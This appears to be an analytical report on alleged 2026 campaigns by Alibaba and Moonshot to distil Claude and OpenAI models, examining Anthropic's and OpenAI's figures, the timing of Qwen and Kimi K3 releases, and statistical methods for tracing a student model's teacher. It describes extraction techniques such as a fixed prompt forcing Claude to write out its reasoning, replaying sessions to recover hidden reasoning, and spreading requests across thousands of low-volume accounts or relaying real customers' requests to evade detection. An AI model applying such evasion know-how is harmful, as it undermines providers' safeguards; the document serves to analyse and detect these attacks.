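Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude to Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company that develops the Qwen models. This is more than the 100 million prompts sent to Gemini. Anthropic reported the figure in September 2026, three months after telling two US senators about 28.8 million exchanges. The two figures cover overlapping periods, and Anthropic has not explained how they relate.

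### The June letter and the September report

Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, wrote to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee on 10 June, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft*. The letter became public two weeks later. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reported that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen lab had allegedly used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The committee held a hearing on AI the day after the letter, so Anthropic may have ended its count on 5 June because it needed the figures, not because the activity had stopped.

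Going by those dates, Anthropic detected the campaign and attributed it to Alibaba within 49 days of the first exchange it counted. OpenAI had taken almost 13 months to set out its case against DeepSeek.

Anthropic published the larger total, which covers May to July, on 10 September (Jayaprakash 2026, Reuters). Anthropic said Alibaba used two main pools of accounts, the first of which held nearly 5,000. It did not give the size of the second pool or mention the June total.

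| | June letter | September report |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 22 April to 5 June (45 days) | May to July (92 days) |
| Exchanges | 28.8 million | 151 million |
| Accounts | Almost 25,000 in all | More than 3,500 at the peak |
| Average exchanges a day | 640,000 | 1.64 million |
| Peak exchanges a day | Not given | Nearly 3 million |
| Exchanges per account | About 1,150 | Unknown |
| Exchanges per account per day | 26 on average | About 850 at the peak |

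The last cell of the September column needs careful reading because Anthropic gave 3,500 as the number of accounts behind the peak, not the whole campaign. The first pool alone had more than 3,500 accounts. *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), in the Brazilian magazine Exame, mistakenly spreads all 151 million exchanges over the 3,500 accounts, which would make about 43,000 each.

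The peak rate per account is about 33 times the June average, though much of the difference could come from how Anthropic counted accounts. Its June figure covers every account Alibaba used in 45 days, including any that lasted only an hour. If those accounts sent 850 exchanges a day while they were active, each would have reached 1,150 exchanges in about 33 hours. Anthropic may have banned them at that point. Just Security reports that in the February cases, new accounts replaced banned ones within hours. The accounts may also have run out of credit. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that resellers collect free sign-up credits in bulk, and an account opened for its free credit is of little use once that credit is spent.

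Accounts probably lasted longer over the summer. At 1,150 exchanges per account, Alibaba would have needed about 131,000 accounts to reach 151 million exchanges, which would make the second pool about 25 times the size of the first.

The rate also affects how quickly a provider can judge an account from that account's traffic alone. An account sending 26 exchanges a day takes about three weeks to reach the 575 requests in the earlier example, while one sending 850 a day takes 16 hours.

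### One campaign or two

Both counts cover the 36 days from 1 May to 5 June, so adding them to get 180 million may count some exchanges twice.

The September figure must still include much new activity. If Alibaba never sent more than 3 million exchanges a day, it sent at most 108 million in those 36 days, so at least 43 million of the 151 million came after 5 June. By the same reasoning, at least 28 million came after 10 June, by which time Anthropic had named Alibaba to the senators.

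The September count also probably includes some exchanges from before the end of the June letter's period. For all 151 million to have happened later, in the 56 days from 6 June to the end of July, they would have had to average 2.7 million a day, close to the peak daily rate. Anthropic also says the activity began in May.

Anthropic most likely measured a single long operation at two points. Both times, it said that Alibaba wanted Claude's abilities in software engineering and long agentic tasks, and in September it treated all of Alibaba's activity as one case. Even so, Alibaba's pace could have followed very different patterns. If the June count was complete and the pace was steady within each period, before and after 5 June, Alibaba sent about 23 million of the 151 million exchanges by that date. It then more than tripled its pace, from 640,000 a day to 2.3 million, after Anthropic had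 identified it. If Alibaba instead kept the same pace from May to July, it had already sent 59 million by 5 June, and Anthropic had missed more than half of them.

Two teams at Alibaba could also have run separate campaigns at the same time, though the published figures don't settle this. The total of 25,000 accounts slightly supports the idea because the first pool held far fewer, but a second pool of 20,000 would also explain the difference.

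It is also unclear whether there was ever a pause. Anthropic says that when it banned the first pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. A ban around 5 June might explain why the first count ends then, but Anthropic has not said when the ban happened.

A much broader restriction in June seems to have made no difference either. According to Freifeld, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest models, Fable and Mythos, on 12 June, and Anthropic switched them off worldwide. The government lifted the controls at the end of the month. Uren thought they would probably have prevented Chinese distillation because they shut everyone out, but they did not cover Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the models Anthropic says Alibaba was targeting.

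### The fixed prompt

According to Anthropic, Alibaba's software inserted the same prompt into every request. The prompt made Claude write out its reasoning as ordinary text before answering, and Alibaba saved the results and converted them into training examples. Exame reports that the prompt allowed Anthropic to attribute all the activity to one coordinated effort. Anthropic does not say this in the distillation section of its report, and it does not say when it first noticed the prompt.

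A fixed prompt should be strong evidence of a campaign. If a campaign account always sends a particular passage, and an ordinary account sends it once in a million requests, then a single request supplies 13.8 nats of evidence. The provider in the earlier example needed only about 11.5 nats to ban an account. A provider that knew the wording could therefore have blocked the first request, even from a brand-new account, yet Alibaba completed 151 million exchanges.

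Anthropic may have recognised the prompt late. Thousands of separate accounts rarely send the same text, but users of a popular coding tool do whenever the tool adds its own instructions, so a shared prompt would not necessarily have looked suspicious. Once investigators had connected this prompt with Alibaba, they could have found the rest of the campaign with a single search of months of stored requests. The prompt would then have made the exchanges easy to count, but only after it was too late to prevent them.

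Anthropic might instead have known about the prompt and let the requests through while it traced the rest of the operation, as it may have done with MiniMax. This may explain some of the delay before 10 June. It is a weaker explanation for the 28 million or more exchanges that followed, because Anthropic had identified the organisation by then, though it may still have been looking for the second pool.

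A block might also have failed, because Alibaba could have reworded the prompt. In the same report, Anthropic describes an unnamed lab that sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for extracting reasoning, and then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. A lab that works this way has many alternatives if one prompt is blocked. But a block would have given Alibaba a strong reason to change the prompt, so if a single prompt does connect all 151 million exchanges, Anthropic probably wasn't blocking it effectively for most of that time.

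Late recognition seems the most likely of these explanations, and it fits the version of events in which Anthropic went back and found exchanges it had missed in June. It would mean that Anthropic's automatic defences failed to detect the prompt for weeks, including after the company strengthened its classifiers for the launch of Fable 5, which was available by 12 June.

The reasoning prompt links requests to one another but, like the synchronised timing in the DeepSeek case, does not show who sent them. Anthropic has not published the evidence that identified Alibaba, but some of it may have come from Alibaba's other work with Claude. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude to help build its internal model-development infrastructure, to create reinforcement learning environments and to research model architecture. Such requests can contain a company's own code and file names. They would not have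 needed the reasoning prompt, and Anthropic does not say whether the 151 million includes them.

### The Qwen releases

Anthropic says that Alibaba used the transcripts to distil Claude's capabilities into Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. It doesn't give the models' release dates, and those of Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 are hard to reconcile with the dates of collection. Alibaba released its first Qwen 3.5 model in mid-February 2026 and its first Qwen 3.6 model in early April. The earliest exchange in either of Anthropic's counts took place on 22 April, so neither model can have been trained on the exchanges Anthropic counted. The first Qwen 3.5 model also came out less than two weeks after Opus 4.6, the older of the two Claude models that Alibaba allegedly targeted.

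Alibaba may have started collecting earlier than the counts suggest. Opus 4.6 had been available for about eight weeks when the first Qwen 3.6 model appeared, long enough to gather a dataset and fine-tune a model on it. If Alibaba did this, the campaign began by March at the latest, and Anthropic took at least ten weeks, not seven, to attribute it.

The version numbers could also refer to later releases, as they may in the US agencies' claims about DeepSeek and MiniMax. Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 are families of models, and Alibaba could have used the transcripts for members it finished after April.

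Anthropic's statement has a third possible reading. A lab can test a new dataset by fine-tuning a model it already has and checking whether the scores improve, as Muennighoff and colleagues did with Qwen2.5 in *s1*. Alibaba could have distilled Claude into Qwen 3.5 this way months after the model's release, and kept the result private.

Qwen 3.7 fits the timing most easily because it is the latest of the three, but how many of the exchanges it could have used depends on when Alibaba finished training it. A version completed in mid-May could have drawn on about 15 million of the exchanges in the June letter, more than ten times the size of the largest open dataset described earlier. It could not have used anything Alibaba collected in June or July, when most of the 151 million exchanges probably took place. Much of the material may therefore have gone into a model that Anthropic has not named,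 or Alibaba may not have used it yet.

Anthropic did not report how much the transcripts improved any of the Qwen models, or explain how it knew which versions Alibaba had trained on the transcripts. Alibaba's use of Claude to develop its training infrastructure is again a possible source of that information, since engineers who ask for help with a training run may mention the model they are training.

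### Alibaba's response and outside opinion

Alibaba has not publicly answered either accusation in any detail. It did not immediately respond to Reuters in June, and Chen and Zhang had received no reply when they published their article the next day. It did not comment on the September report either, according to Exame.

Alibaba's closest thing to a public reaction came in early July, when it banned its employees from using Claude Code. Hale (2026), in *Alibaba is banning its workers from using Claude Code*, linked the ban to security concerns, because the tool had been tracking whether people were using it from China. The ban suggests that some employees had been using Claude Code despite Anthropic's restrictions on China. However, using Claude to write software is different from training a model on its outputs, which Alibaba did not address.

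Alibaba has challenged another American accusation in court. The Pentagon added it to a list of Chinese military companies on 8 June, and Alibaba sued over the listing on 23 June, the day before Anthropic's letter became public. Alibaba's shares fell 4.4% in Hong Kong the day after news of the letter, while an index of Chinese technology companies fell 1.6%, according to Free Press Journal. One analyst expected little damage to Alibaba's reputation because Anthropic had already accused other Chinese companies of the same thing.

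Tian Feng, the former SenseTime institute head quoted by Chen and Zhang, accused Anthropic of using litigation to protect a monopoly. But Anthropic had made its accusation against Alibaba in a letter to senators, not in a lawsuit.

Uren, who writes a cybersecurity newsletter, accepted Anthropic's figures and focused on how the government could respond. Anthropic had pointed out in the letter that Alibaba trades its shares in New York and does business in the United States, which gives American regulators some power over it. Uren agreed that penalties against particular companies were more promising than the government's other proposals, but he doubted that the Trump administration would risk its relations with China by imposing them.

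He also relayed Anthropic's complaint that the campaign was "brazen" because it came just weeks after the White House had promised to act against distillation. By Anthropic's dates, the campaign began on 22 April, the day before the White House memo, but nearly all of it took place afterwards.

The NSA, CISA and FBI also named Alibaba in their September advisory, but the advisory may not be independent of Anthropic's findings. Anthropic used the June letter, like its February disclosure, to argue for tighter chip controls, and also asked Congress to penalise labs that distil American models. Anthropic's spokesperson declined to go into detail when CNBC asked about the letter, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*.

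## Moonshot: a July campaign attributed in September

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Moonshot AI of distilling their models. Anthropic attributed millions of exchanges with Claude to Moonshot in February 2026 and many more in September. On 30 September, OpenAI wrote that people associated with Moonshot were at the core of a July campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The numbers OpenAI reported are far smaller than Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, but OpenAI dated the campaign's start, peak and end, which Anthropic has rarely done.

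### From 1 July to 30 September

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since 1 July |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July | Low-volume activity begins | 0 |
| 24 and 25 July | More than 4,000 users send 16,000 extraction requests | 23 to 24 |
| By 28 July | OpenAI fully disrupts a cluster of more than 15,000 users | 27 |
| 30 September | OpenAI publishes its findings | 91 |

OpenAI stopped the campaign within 27 days and published its findings 64 days later. Those 64 days cover most or all of both the attribution lag and the disclosure lag, but OpenAI has not said when the first ended and the second began. Other providers may have been warned before publication, since OpenAI also shared its findings with the Frontier Model Forum.

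The date of detection is uncertain too. Johnson wrote that OpenAI "first spotted" the activity on 1 July. OpenAI's phrase is "earliest observed activity", which could equally describe requests that investigators found later in the logs. If OpenAI noticed the campaign on its first day, it let the campaign run for almost four weeks. If it first noticed the spike of 24 July, detection took about 23 days and cutting off access took only four more. The later date seems more likely, because a small number of odd requests is much easier to miss than 16,000 in two days.

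Even the campaign's start date is somewhat uncertain. Tom's Hardware reported that independent researchers tested a similar extraction method on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July. Some of the low-volume activity could have been theirs. If so, the campaign began later, and OpenAI detected it faster, than the table suggests.

News reports also differ on how the number of suspicious users reached 15,000. Johnson writes that it climbed to 15,000 by 28 July, which would mean that the campaign almost quadrupled in three days. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, OpenAI found the larger cluster by further investigating related prompts, so many of those users may have been active before the spike. Neither report gives the number of requests the whole cluster sent, so the volume before disruption is unknown.

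### Four requests per user

On 24 and 25 July, the average user sent slightly fewer than four extraction requests. At the earlier example's 0.02 nats of evidence per request, four requests would move the odds that an account belongs to a campaign from 1:999 to about 1:922. A provider that judged accounts one by one would have learned almost nothing. If it had linked all 4,000 users, the same traffic would have supplied, in under two hours, the 575 requests it needed.

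Requests for hidden reasoning should be easier to recognise than that. If each one provides 2 nats of evidence, the figure used for the Gemini case, four requests would bring the odds to about 3 to 1 in favour of a campaign. That would justify an investigation, but if a provider banned users at those odds, about a quarter of the bans would be mistaken.

A request is also stronger evidence when the provider knows what to look for. OpenAI said some of the extraction attempts were novel. A classifier trained on older methods might have given those requests no special weight until someone worked out what they were for. After that, OpenAI could search its logs for the pattern, as Anthropic could with Alibaba's fixed prompt, and even one matching request might be enough to link a user to the campaign. This may be how OpenAI got from 4,000 users to 15,000.

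The average could hide large differences between users. A few hundred busy accounts might have sent most of the requests while thousands of others sent only one. The 16,000 counts only requests that matched the pattern, and the same users may also have sent many ordinary ones.

The low average could also come from thousands of curious people each trying a trick for exposing hidden reasoning a few times after it circulated online. However, OpenAI said that it had banned or restricted fraudulent accounts and tightened its controls on new sign-ups, which fits accounts opened for the purpose better than hobbyists.

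OpenAI described the requests as attempts that did not necessarily work, and it has not published a success rate. If one in ten had worked, the two-day spike would have yielded 1,600 reasoning traces. *s1* used only 1,000 examples, though Muennighoff and colleagues chose them very carefully. OpenAI has since closed the flaw that some of the requests exploited.

### How far OpenAI's attribution goes

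OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to individuals associated with Moonshot, but said it was unclear whether all the operators were a single actor. Tom's Hardware noted that OpenAI did not say how many of the users were linked to Moonshot. The core cluster might have included most of the 15,000 users or only a few hundred, so the public cannot tell how much of the campaign was Moonshot's.

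"Individuals associated with Moonshot" is loose enough to cover employees, contractors or perhaps a supplier of training data. Johnson's paraphrase, "individuals working on behalf of Moonshot AI", is a stronger claim. OpenAI had been more specific in February, when it told Congress about accounts associated with DeepSeek employees. According to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, OpenAI made the same distinction on 20 November, attributing some extraction attempts to DeepSeek and others to people linked to Moonshot. OpenAI seems to have chosen the words deliberately, either because it could not show that Moonshot had ordered the work or because it preferred not to say so.

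Johnson found no technical evidence or reasoning for the attribution in OpenAI's post, and OpenAI told CyberScoop, his publication, that it would share nothing more "for security reasons". Withholding the details may be prudent, but outsiders can't check the attribution without them.

The shared extraction pattern cannot tie the requests to Moonshot, because more than one lab used similar methods. Anthropic says that both Moonshot and DeepSeek recovered Claude's hidden reasoning by replaying material from earlier sessions. If OpenAI found its 15,000 users by searching for similar prompts, they could easily include people with no connection to Moonshot.

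If Anthropic's finding is correct, Moonshot had the technique and an interest in using it during the same months, which gives OpenAI's attribution some support. But the two findings may not be independent. OpenAI published 22 days after the US agencies named Moonshot and 20 days after Anthropic did, so it could have drawn on information from either.

### Moonshot's requests to Claude

In its February disclosure, Anthropic attributed more than 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot. The requests concerned coding, data analysis, computer vision, using software tools and developing agents that operate a computer. By Anthropic's account, in a later phase Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's hidden reasoning traces, at least four months before the campaign against OpenAI began.

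Anthropic said the request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. If senior staff were involved, the campaign is unlikely to have been a junior researcher's private project. A match to public profiles is weaker evidence than a match to private details, because anyone can copy a public profile when opening an account. But a reseller unconnected to Moonshot would have little reason to impersonate its senior staff.

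Moonshot used hundreds of fraudulent accounts of several types, through more than one access route. Anthropic says this variety made it harder to see that the accounts belonged together. Accounts opened in the same way tend to share payment details, sign-up records and usage limits, which an investigator can compare. A university account and a cloud platform account may share none of these. Anthropic responded by strengthening its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes it said operators of fake accounts exploited most often.

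In September, Anthropic attributed to Moonshot over 23 million further exchanges that took place between May and July. That is nearly seven times the February total and averages 250,000 a day. Anthropic never said how long the first campaign lasted, so it is unclear whether the daily rate rose. At its average rate, Moonshot would have sent Claude as many requests as the 16,000 in OpenAI's spike in about an hour and a half. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because OpenAI counted only requests with a particular pattern, while Anthropic counted everything it could attribute to Moonshot.

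The number of requests per account is more revealing.

| Activity | Requests | Accounts or users | Average for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot and Claude, disclosed in February | 3.4 million | Hundreds | More than 3,400 |
| Moonshot and Claude, ten days of relayed requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 56 |
| OpenAI's campaign, 24 and 25 July | 16,000 | More than 4,000 | Just under 4 |

An account that sends 3,400 requests sends about six times the 575 in the earlier example, while one that sends 56 sends about a tenth of it. The figures suggest a move towards using many accounts that each do very little, which would make sense if providers were getting better at judging single accounts. But the three rows cover periods of different lengths, and the two companies may not count users in the same way.

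### Customers' requests as cover

According to Anthropic, during the ten-day episode Moonshot silently forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude, mostly to Opus models, through a proxy network and displayed Claude's replies as though they came from Kimi. It saved at least some of the exchanges and built a pipeline to extract Claude's reasoning from them for training.

Real customers' requests disguise a distillation campaign well because the customers want the answers. The requests lack the repetition and narrow focus that can give away prompts a lab has written itself, because people who use different chatbots for coding and analysis ask much the same things. They also arrive when people are awake and working.

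Most of the 5,380 accounts appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. An investigator looking at one would have seen what seemed to be a light user in a country where Anthropic does business, sending five or six requests a day.

One Moonshot customer, whom Anthropic judged likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data on a single person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and asked whether the person was behaving abnormally. Another customer, an engineer building an internal system for a large state-owned company, sent requests that exposed code and working credentials from several Chinese firms. What they sent suggests that they, like DeepSeek's customers, did not realise they were using Claude, although Anthropic says it does not know whether Moonshot had told them.

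Such material can also show a provider that someone in China is using an account registered elsewhere. That is evidence of unauthorised access, but it does not show that anyone is saving the replies to train a model, because any reseller with Chinese customers would produce the same evidence.

The attempt to recover hidden reasoning was probably the easiest part of this arrangement to detect. A forwarded request returned an answer and, at most, a protected version of the reasoning behind it. To obtain the full trace, Moonshot later had to send Claude a different kind of request, one that its customers had no reason to send. A provider that recognises these later requests could search for the earlier exchanges they refer to and find accounts that had looked harmless. Anthropic has not said whether it discovered the forwarding this way.

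Training may not have been Moonshot's only motive. Kimi K3 attracted so many users that Moonshot ran short of computing power and stopped accepting new registrations within days, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. Moonshot might have forwarded requests to keep serving its customers. Anthropic has not dated the ten days, so they may not coincide with the shortage. At Moonshot's average rate, the relayed requests would make up only about 12% of ten days' traffic.

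### Fable 5 and Kimi K3

Moonshot released K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026. In blind tests by the evaluation company Arena, developers preferred it for front-end coding to every leading American model, including Claude Fable 5 (Axios, *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results*, 2026). Moonshot said K3 still trailed Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

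Six days later, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 to develop K3. He wrote that the company had built an internal platform for large-scale distillation that could switch quickly between methods of access. CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* noted that he did not explain how the government knew. The government may have had its own source, because a provider's logs would not normally show a lab's internal platform. The logs could show it if Moonshot's engineers had used Claude to build the platform, as Anthropic says Alibaba's and SenseTime's engineers did with some of their systems.

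The dates make the accusation harder to believe but do not rule it out. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, 37 days before K3 came out, but the Commerce Department's restrictions kept it offline from 12 June to the end of the month. Fable 5 was therefore available for roughly half of those 37 days, about three days in June and a little over two weeks in July.

Three days could have been enough for Moonshot to collect a useful dataset. At 250,000 exchanges a day, it would have gathered 750,000, close to the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to train its small student models. Moonshot could then have trained on its exchanges while Fable 5 was unavailable. This assumes that Moonshot had its prompts and accounts ready on launch day and that Anthropic's newly strengthened classifiers did not stop it. MiniMax had redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours, so such a quick start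 is at least conceivable.

Moonshot would have had much less time to use the data. Pretraining a model as large as K3 probably takes months, and most of it must have been finished by 9 June. Fable 5's outputs could have entered only during the last stages of training, perhaps in a final round of fine-tuning. Lambert judged that Fable 5 came out too late to influence K3. He is probably right about most of K3's abilities, but the outputs could still have improved a few of them late in training.

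In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the accusation in stronger terms, saying that Moonshot had extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3, but they gave no volume or date. Their list of 18 entries for Moonshot oddly includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI released for others to use and modify, and names one Google image model twice, under its official name and its nickname. Apart from Fable 5, the models on the list all date from 2025 or earlier. The list omits every Opus model that Anthropic released in 2026, even though Anthropic says Moonshot was sending most of its relayed requests to Opus. The Fable 5 claim may therefore have come from a different source than the rest of the list.

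Anthropic's own report, published two days after the advisory, offers little support. Its account of Moonshot does not mention Fable 5. Anthropic says that only one of its distillation cases involved Fable or Mythos-class models, and it describes attempts on Fable only in the Zhipu case. Zhipu tried to obtain the model's cybersecurity abilities but gave up because of the safeguards.

The agencies and Anthropic could both be right if Moonshot obtained Fable 5's outputs indirectly, for example by buying saved conversations from a reseller, as SenseTime allegedly did. Such a sale would not appear in Anthropic's logs. The agencies might also have evidence that Anthropic lacks or has chosen not to publish. Without an explanation like these, it is odd that Anthropic's own report does not include the claim that Moonshot copied its model.

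The most visible evidence came from K3's own answers. Users circulated a screenshot in which it called itself Claude, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that it did so in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider. Even if distillation caused this, the answers would not show that Fable 5 was the source. Anthropic says Moonshot had already collected millions of exchanges from earlier Claude models, and K3 could have picked up the name from any of those.

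Moonshot denied in July that K3 was the product of distillation. As Tom's Hardware reports it, the denial concerns how the model as a whole was made, and would still allow for some use of Claude's outputs along the way. Moonshot did not reply to CyberScoop's request for comment on Kratsios's claim. Several researchers sided with the company, or at least questioned the government's claim, citing the lack of evidence and in some cases K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). The innovations do not rule out distillation, since a lab can design a new kind of model and still train it on a competitor's outputs.

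China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusation outright and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries. That argument might excuse distillation, but it has no bearing on whether Moonshot did it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a translation of the ministry's statement, with a summary, as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*.

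OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was more careful than Kratsios, saying in July that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. The remark suggests that OpenAI attributed the extraction requests to Moonshot no earlier than late July, because it was either still investigating them or had not yet noticed them.

The September attribution added little to the case against K3, because only the low-volume activity of early July took place before the model's release. The spike came eight days after the release, and those requests might have been meant for a later model. If people associated with Moonshot did send them, they did so within three days of a public accusation from the White House.

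## Tracing the teacher from the finished student model

Anyone who can query a released model can test it for traces of a particular teacher. When Kimi K3 called itself Claude, its users had a clue to its training that a provider can rarely get from its own logs. Investigators use account and payment evidence to link a group of accounts to a lab, but someone testing a model already knows which lab made it and is looking for the teacher. Such a test could even expose a lab that bought saved transcripts and never sent the provider a request.

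Testing the finished student comes too late to keep the data from the lab. In the invented campaign, the lab had enough data on 30 March but didn't release its student until 21 September, so outsiders couldn't have tested it until 175 days later. If a lab never releases its student, outsiders can't test it at all. A positive result can still support an accusation or a sanction, or lead a provider to guard its next model more closely.

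### False names and similar answers

*Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) proposes measuring distillation by how readily a model gives a false identity and by how closely its answers resemble another model's. The stricter version of the identity measure counts an answer only if it names another known model and the prompt did not, which excludes cases where the prompt suggested the answer.

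Even when a model gives a false name unprompted, the name is weak evidence of its teacher, because many models do this. *Just Ask* (2026) reports that 11 of 41 models claimed to come from another developer, including one from AllenAI, a non-profit research institute. In tests described in *STEMMA* (2026), most of the models that misstated their origin named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. People often write about these companies' chatbots, so a model can learn the names from ordinary web pages. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) attributes a related error to general training data that mentions popular services. In that error, a model refers users to another company's documentation.

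If a model names itself correctly, that proves even less about whether it was trained on Claude's outputs. A lab can delete every mention of Claude from its training data, and the US agencies say that MiniMax told Claude Code to behave like a MiniMax product.

Comparing the answers themselves is also unreliable. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained students based on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on the outputs of five much larger open models. They scored each student's text for similarity to each possible teacher's. The scores identified the true teacher barely better than guessing, with an average AUC of 0.52. AUC is the probability that a true match scores higher than a false one, so guessing gives 0.5. On one set of science questions, a student of the smaller Llama model resembled the larger Llama slightly more than its own teacher. The facts in a question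 probably determine so much of the answer that any two competent models will use many of the same words.

### Picking the teacher from the student's grammar

Wadhwa and colleagues had more success with grammar. They labelled each word in the teachers' text by part of speech and found the 50 most common sequences of four parts of speech. One might be article, adjective, noun, preposition, as in "a gripping tale of". They trained a simple classifier to recognise each teacher by its use of these sequences, then applied it to the students' text.

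The classifier chose the right teacher out of five between 51% and 71% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20% for guessing. It did best on summaries of medical papers. A classifier based on word sequences scored 44% to 68%, and did slightly better than the first classifier on only one of the seven tasks, general instructions.

Those results are well above chance but far too low to support an accusation. The classifier also always picks one of the five candidates, even for a model that learned from none of them. Using several teachers, or training further on other data, could blur the patterns. Wadhwa and colleagues call the practical implications of their accuracies "a bit unclear".

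### Comparing the student with an earlier version

A model may find Claude's answers easy to predict because it trained on them, or simply because they are clear and conventional. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, try to separate these explanations with an earlier version of the same model. They collect answers from each candidate teacher and calculate

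score = ℓ_earlier − ℓ_student

where ℓ is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to each token of the answer. Suppose that the earlier version gives the tokens of a Claude answer a typical probability of 40% and the student gives them 50%. The score is ln(0.50/0.40), or about 0.22. If answers from other candidates score about 0.05, the student has moved towards Claude in particular.

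To test this, Rawat and colleagues trained 24 small students on about 1,000 examples each and kept the 19 that improved. Their method identified the right teacher from four candidates every time. Using the student's probabilities without those of its earlier version did no better than guessing. With one student model, 32 training examples were enough to identify each of three teachers.

The method also ranked DeepSeek-R1 first among ten candidate teachers for each of seven released models that had trained on R1's outputs, six of them from DeepSeek itself. It got none right when it had only R1's final answers, without the reasoning. This is a serious obstacle for outsiders testing for a teacher that hides its reasoning, but the teacher's own provider has the full traces and could use them.

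Ranking the candidates is easier than deciding whether any of them was the teacher. To decide, Rawat and colleagues required the leading candidate to beat the runner-up by a minimum margin on two sets of prompts. The results depended on whether they had set the margin using other students of the same teacher.

| Students tested | Teacher used to set the margin? | Correctly detected | False accusations with the teacher removed |
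|---|---|---|---|
| 19 trained for the experiment | Yes | 13 | 0 |
| The same 19 | No | 13 | 5 |
| 7 students of DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 6 | 0 |

Removing the real teacher from the list tests the case where the investigator has not considered the true source. Five false accusations in 19 would be far too many for an official attribution. A provider could reduce this risk by training small student models on its own outputs and using them to set the margin.

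The six students that the method missed in the first row had all learned from Llama 3.3, the only teacher in the experiment without reasoning traces. Setting the margin with Llama's other students did not help, because the signs Llama left in a student were too faint.

The method needs a suitable earlier version of the student as a reference. For some students based on Llama, replacing the usual reference with a version that had not learned to follow instructions cut the accuracy from 100% to zero. The method also needs the student's token probabilities, which outsiders can calculate for models with published weights, such as those from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, but not for most commercial chatbots.

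Rawat and colleagues tried the method on DeepSeek-R1, using a much smaller and older DeepSeek model as the reference. OpenAI's o1, which the US agencies left off their list of DeepSeek's teachers, ranked near the top, as did a preview version of Alibaba's QwQ-32B. They also checked for the unusual characters that o1 tends to use. Students known to have trained on o1 scored 0.057 to 0.073 on this check, and R1 scored 0.94.

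A score about 13 times that of the highest known case is hard to interpret, and much of it may be due to the old reference model. DeepSeek has also acknowledged that its web data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Rawat and colleagues call these results preliminary. One of them works at OpenAI, which also helped fund the project.

Rawat and colleagues' test of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's own open models, shows how the method can mislead. R1 and the QwQ preview ranked highest as possible teachers, which taken literally would mean that OpenAI had distilled two Chinese models. The researchers suggest instead that all these models may have been influenced by o1, which ranked low because it hides its reasoning. They also lacked a good reference model and used a version of GPT-2.

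### Agreement with control models

Provenance tests check whether a student agrees with a suspected source more often than unrelated models do. The unrelated models, called controls, show how much agreement to expect by coincidence. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) give every model the same short, random prompts and compare only the next token. They avoid prompts such as "To be or not to", which almost any model would complete the same way.

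Suppose that a student agrees with the suspected teacher on 62% of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 55%. If these were independent samples, the average rate would be 58.5%, and

z = (0.62 − 0.55) / √(2 × 0.585 × 0.415 / 1,000) ≈ 3.2

Chance alone would produce a difference this large in the teacher's favour about once in 1,300 tests, a p-value of roughly 0.0007.

The suspected teacher has to beat every control, and each added comparison raises the chance of a fluke, so Nikolić and colleagues use the Holm correction. With m controls, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/m, the next at most 0.05/(m − 1), and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. The closest control produces the largest p-value, so in this example the teacher passes against all the controls as long as there are no more than 67.

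But the samples are not independent. Both percentages come from the same prompts and the same answers by the student. If a prompt is easy, the student will probably agree with both models, and that prompt reveals nothing about which is closer. McNemar's test uses only the prompts on which the student agrees with one model and not the other. If b is the number on which it agrees only with the teacher, and c the number on which it agrees only with the control, then

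z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

The difference b − c is always 70 here, but the sum depends on how far the two sets of agreements overlap.

| Agrees with both | Teacher only (b) | Control only (c) | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 | 450 | 380 | 2.4 |
| 341 | 279 | 209 | 3.2 |
| 450 | 170 | 100 | 4.3 |
| 550 | 70 | 0 | 8.4 |

The second row assumes independence, so it matches the first calculation. Real models tend to agree on the same prompts, so the true z is probably higher, but 62% and 55% alone aren't enough to calculate it. Repetitive prompts lower z. If the 1,000 prompts were really 100 questions in ten near-identical versions each, z would fall from 3.2 to about 1.

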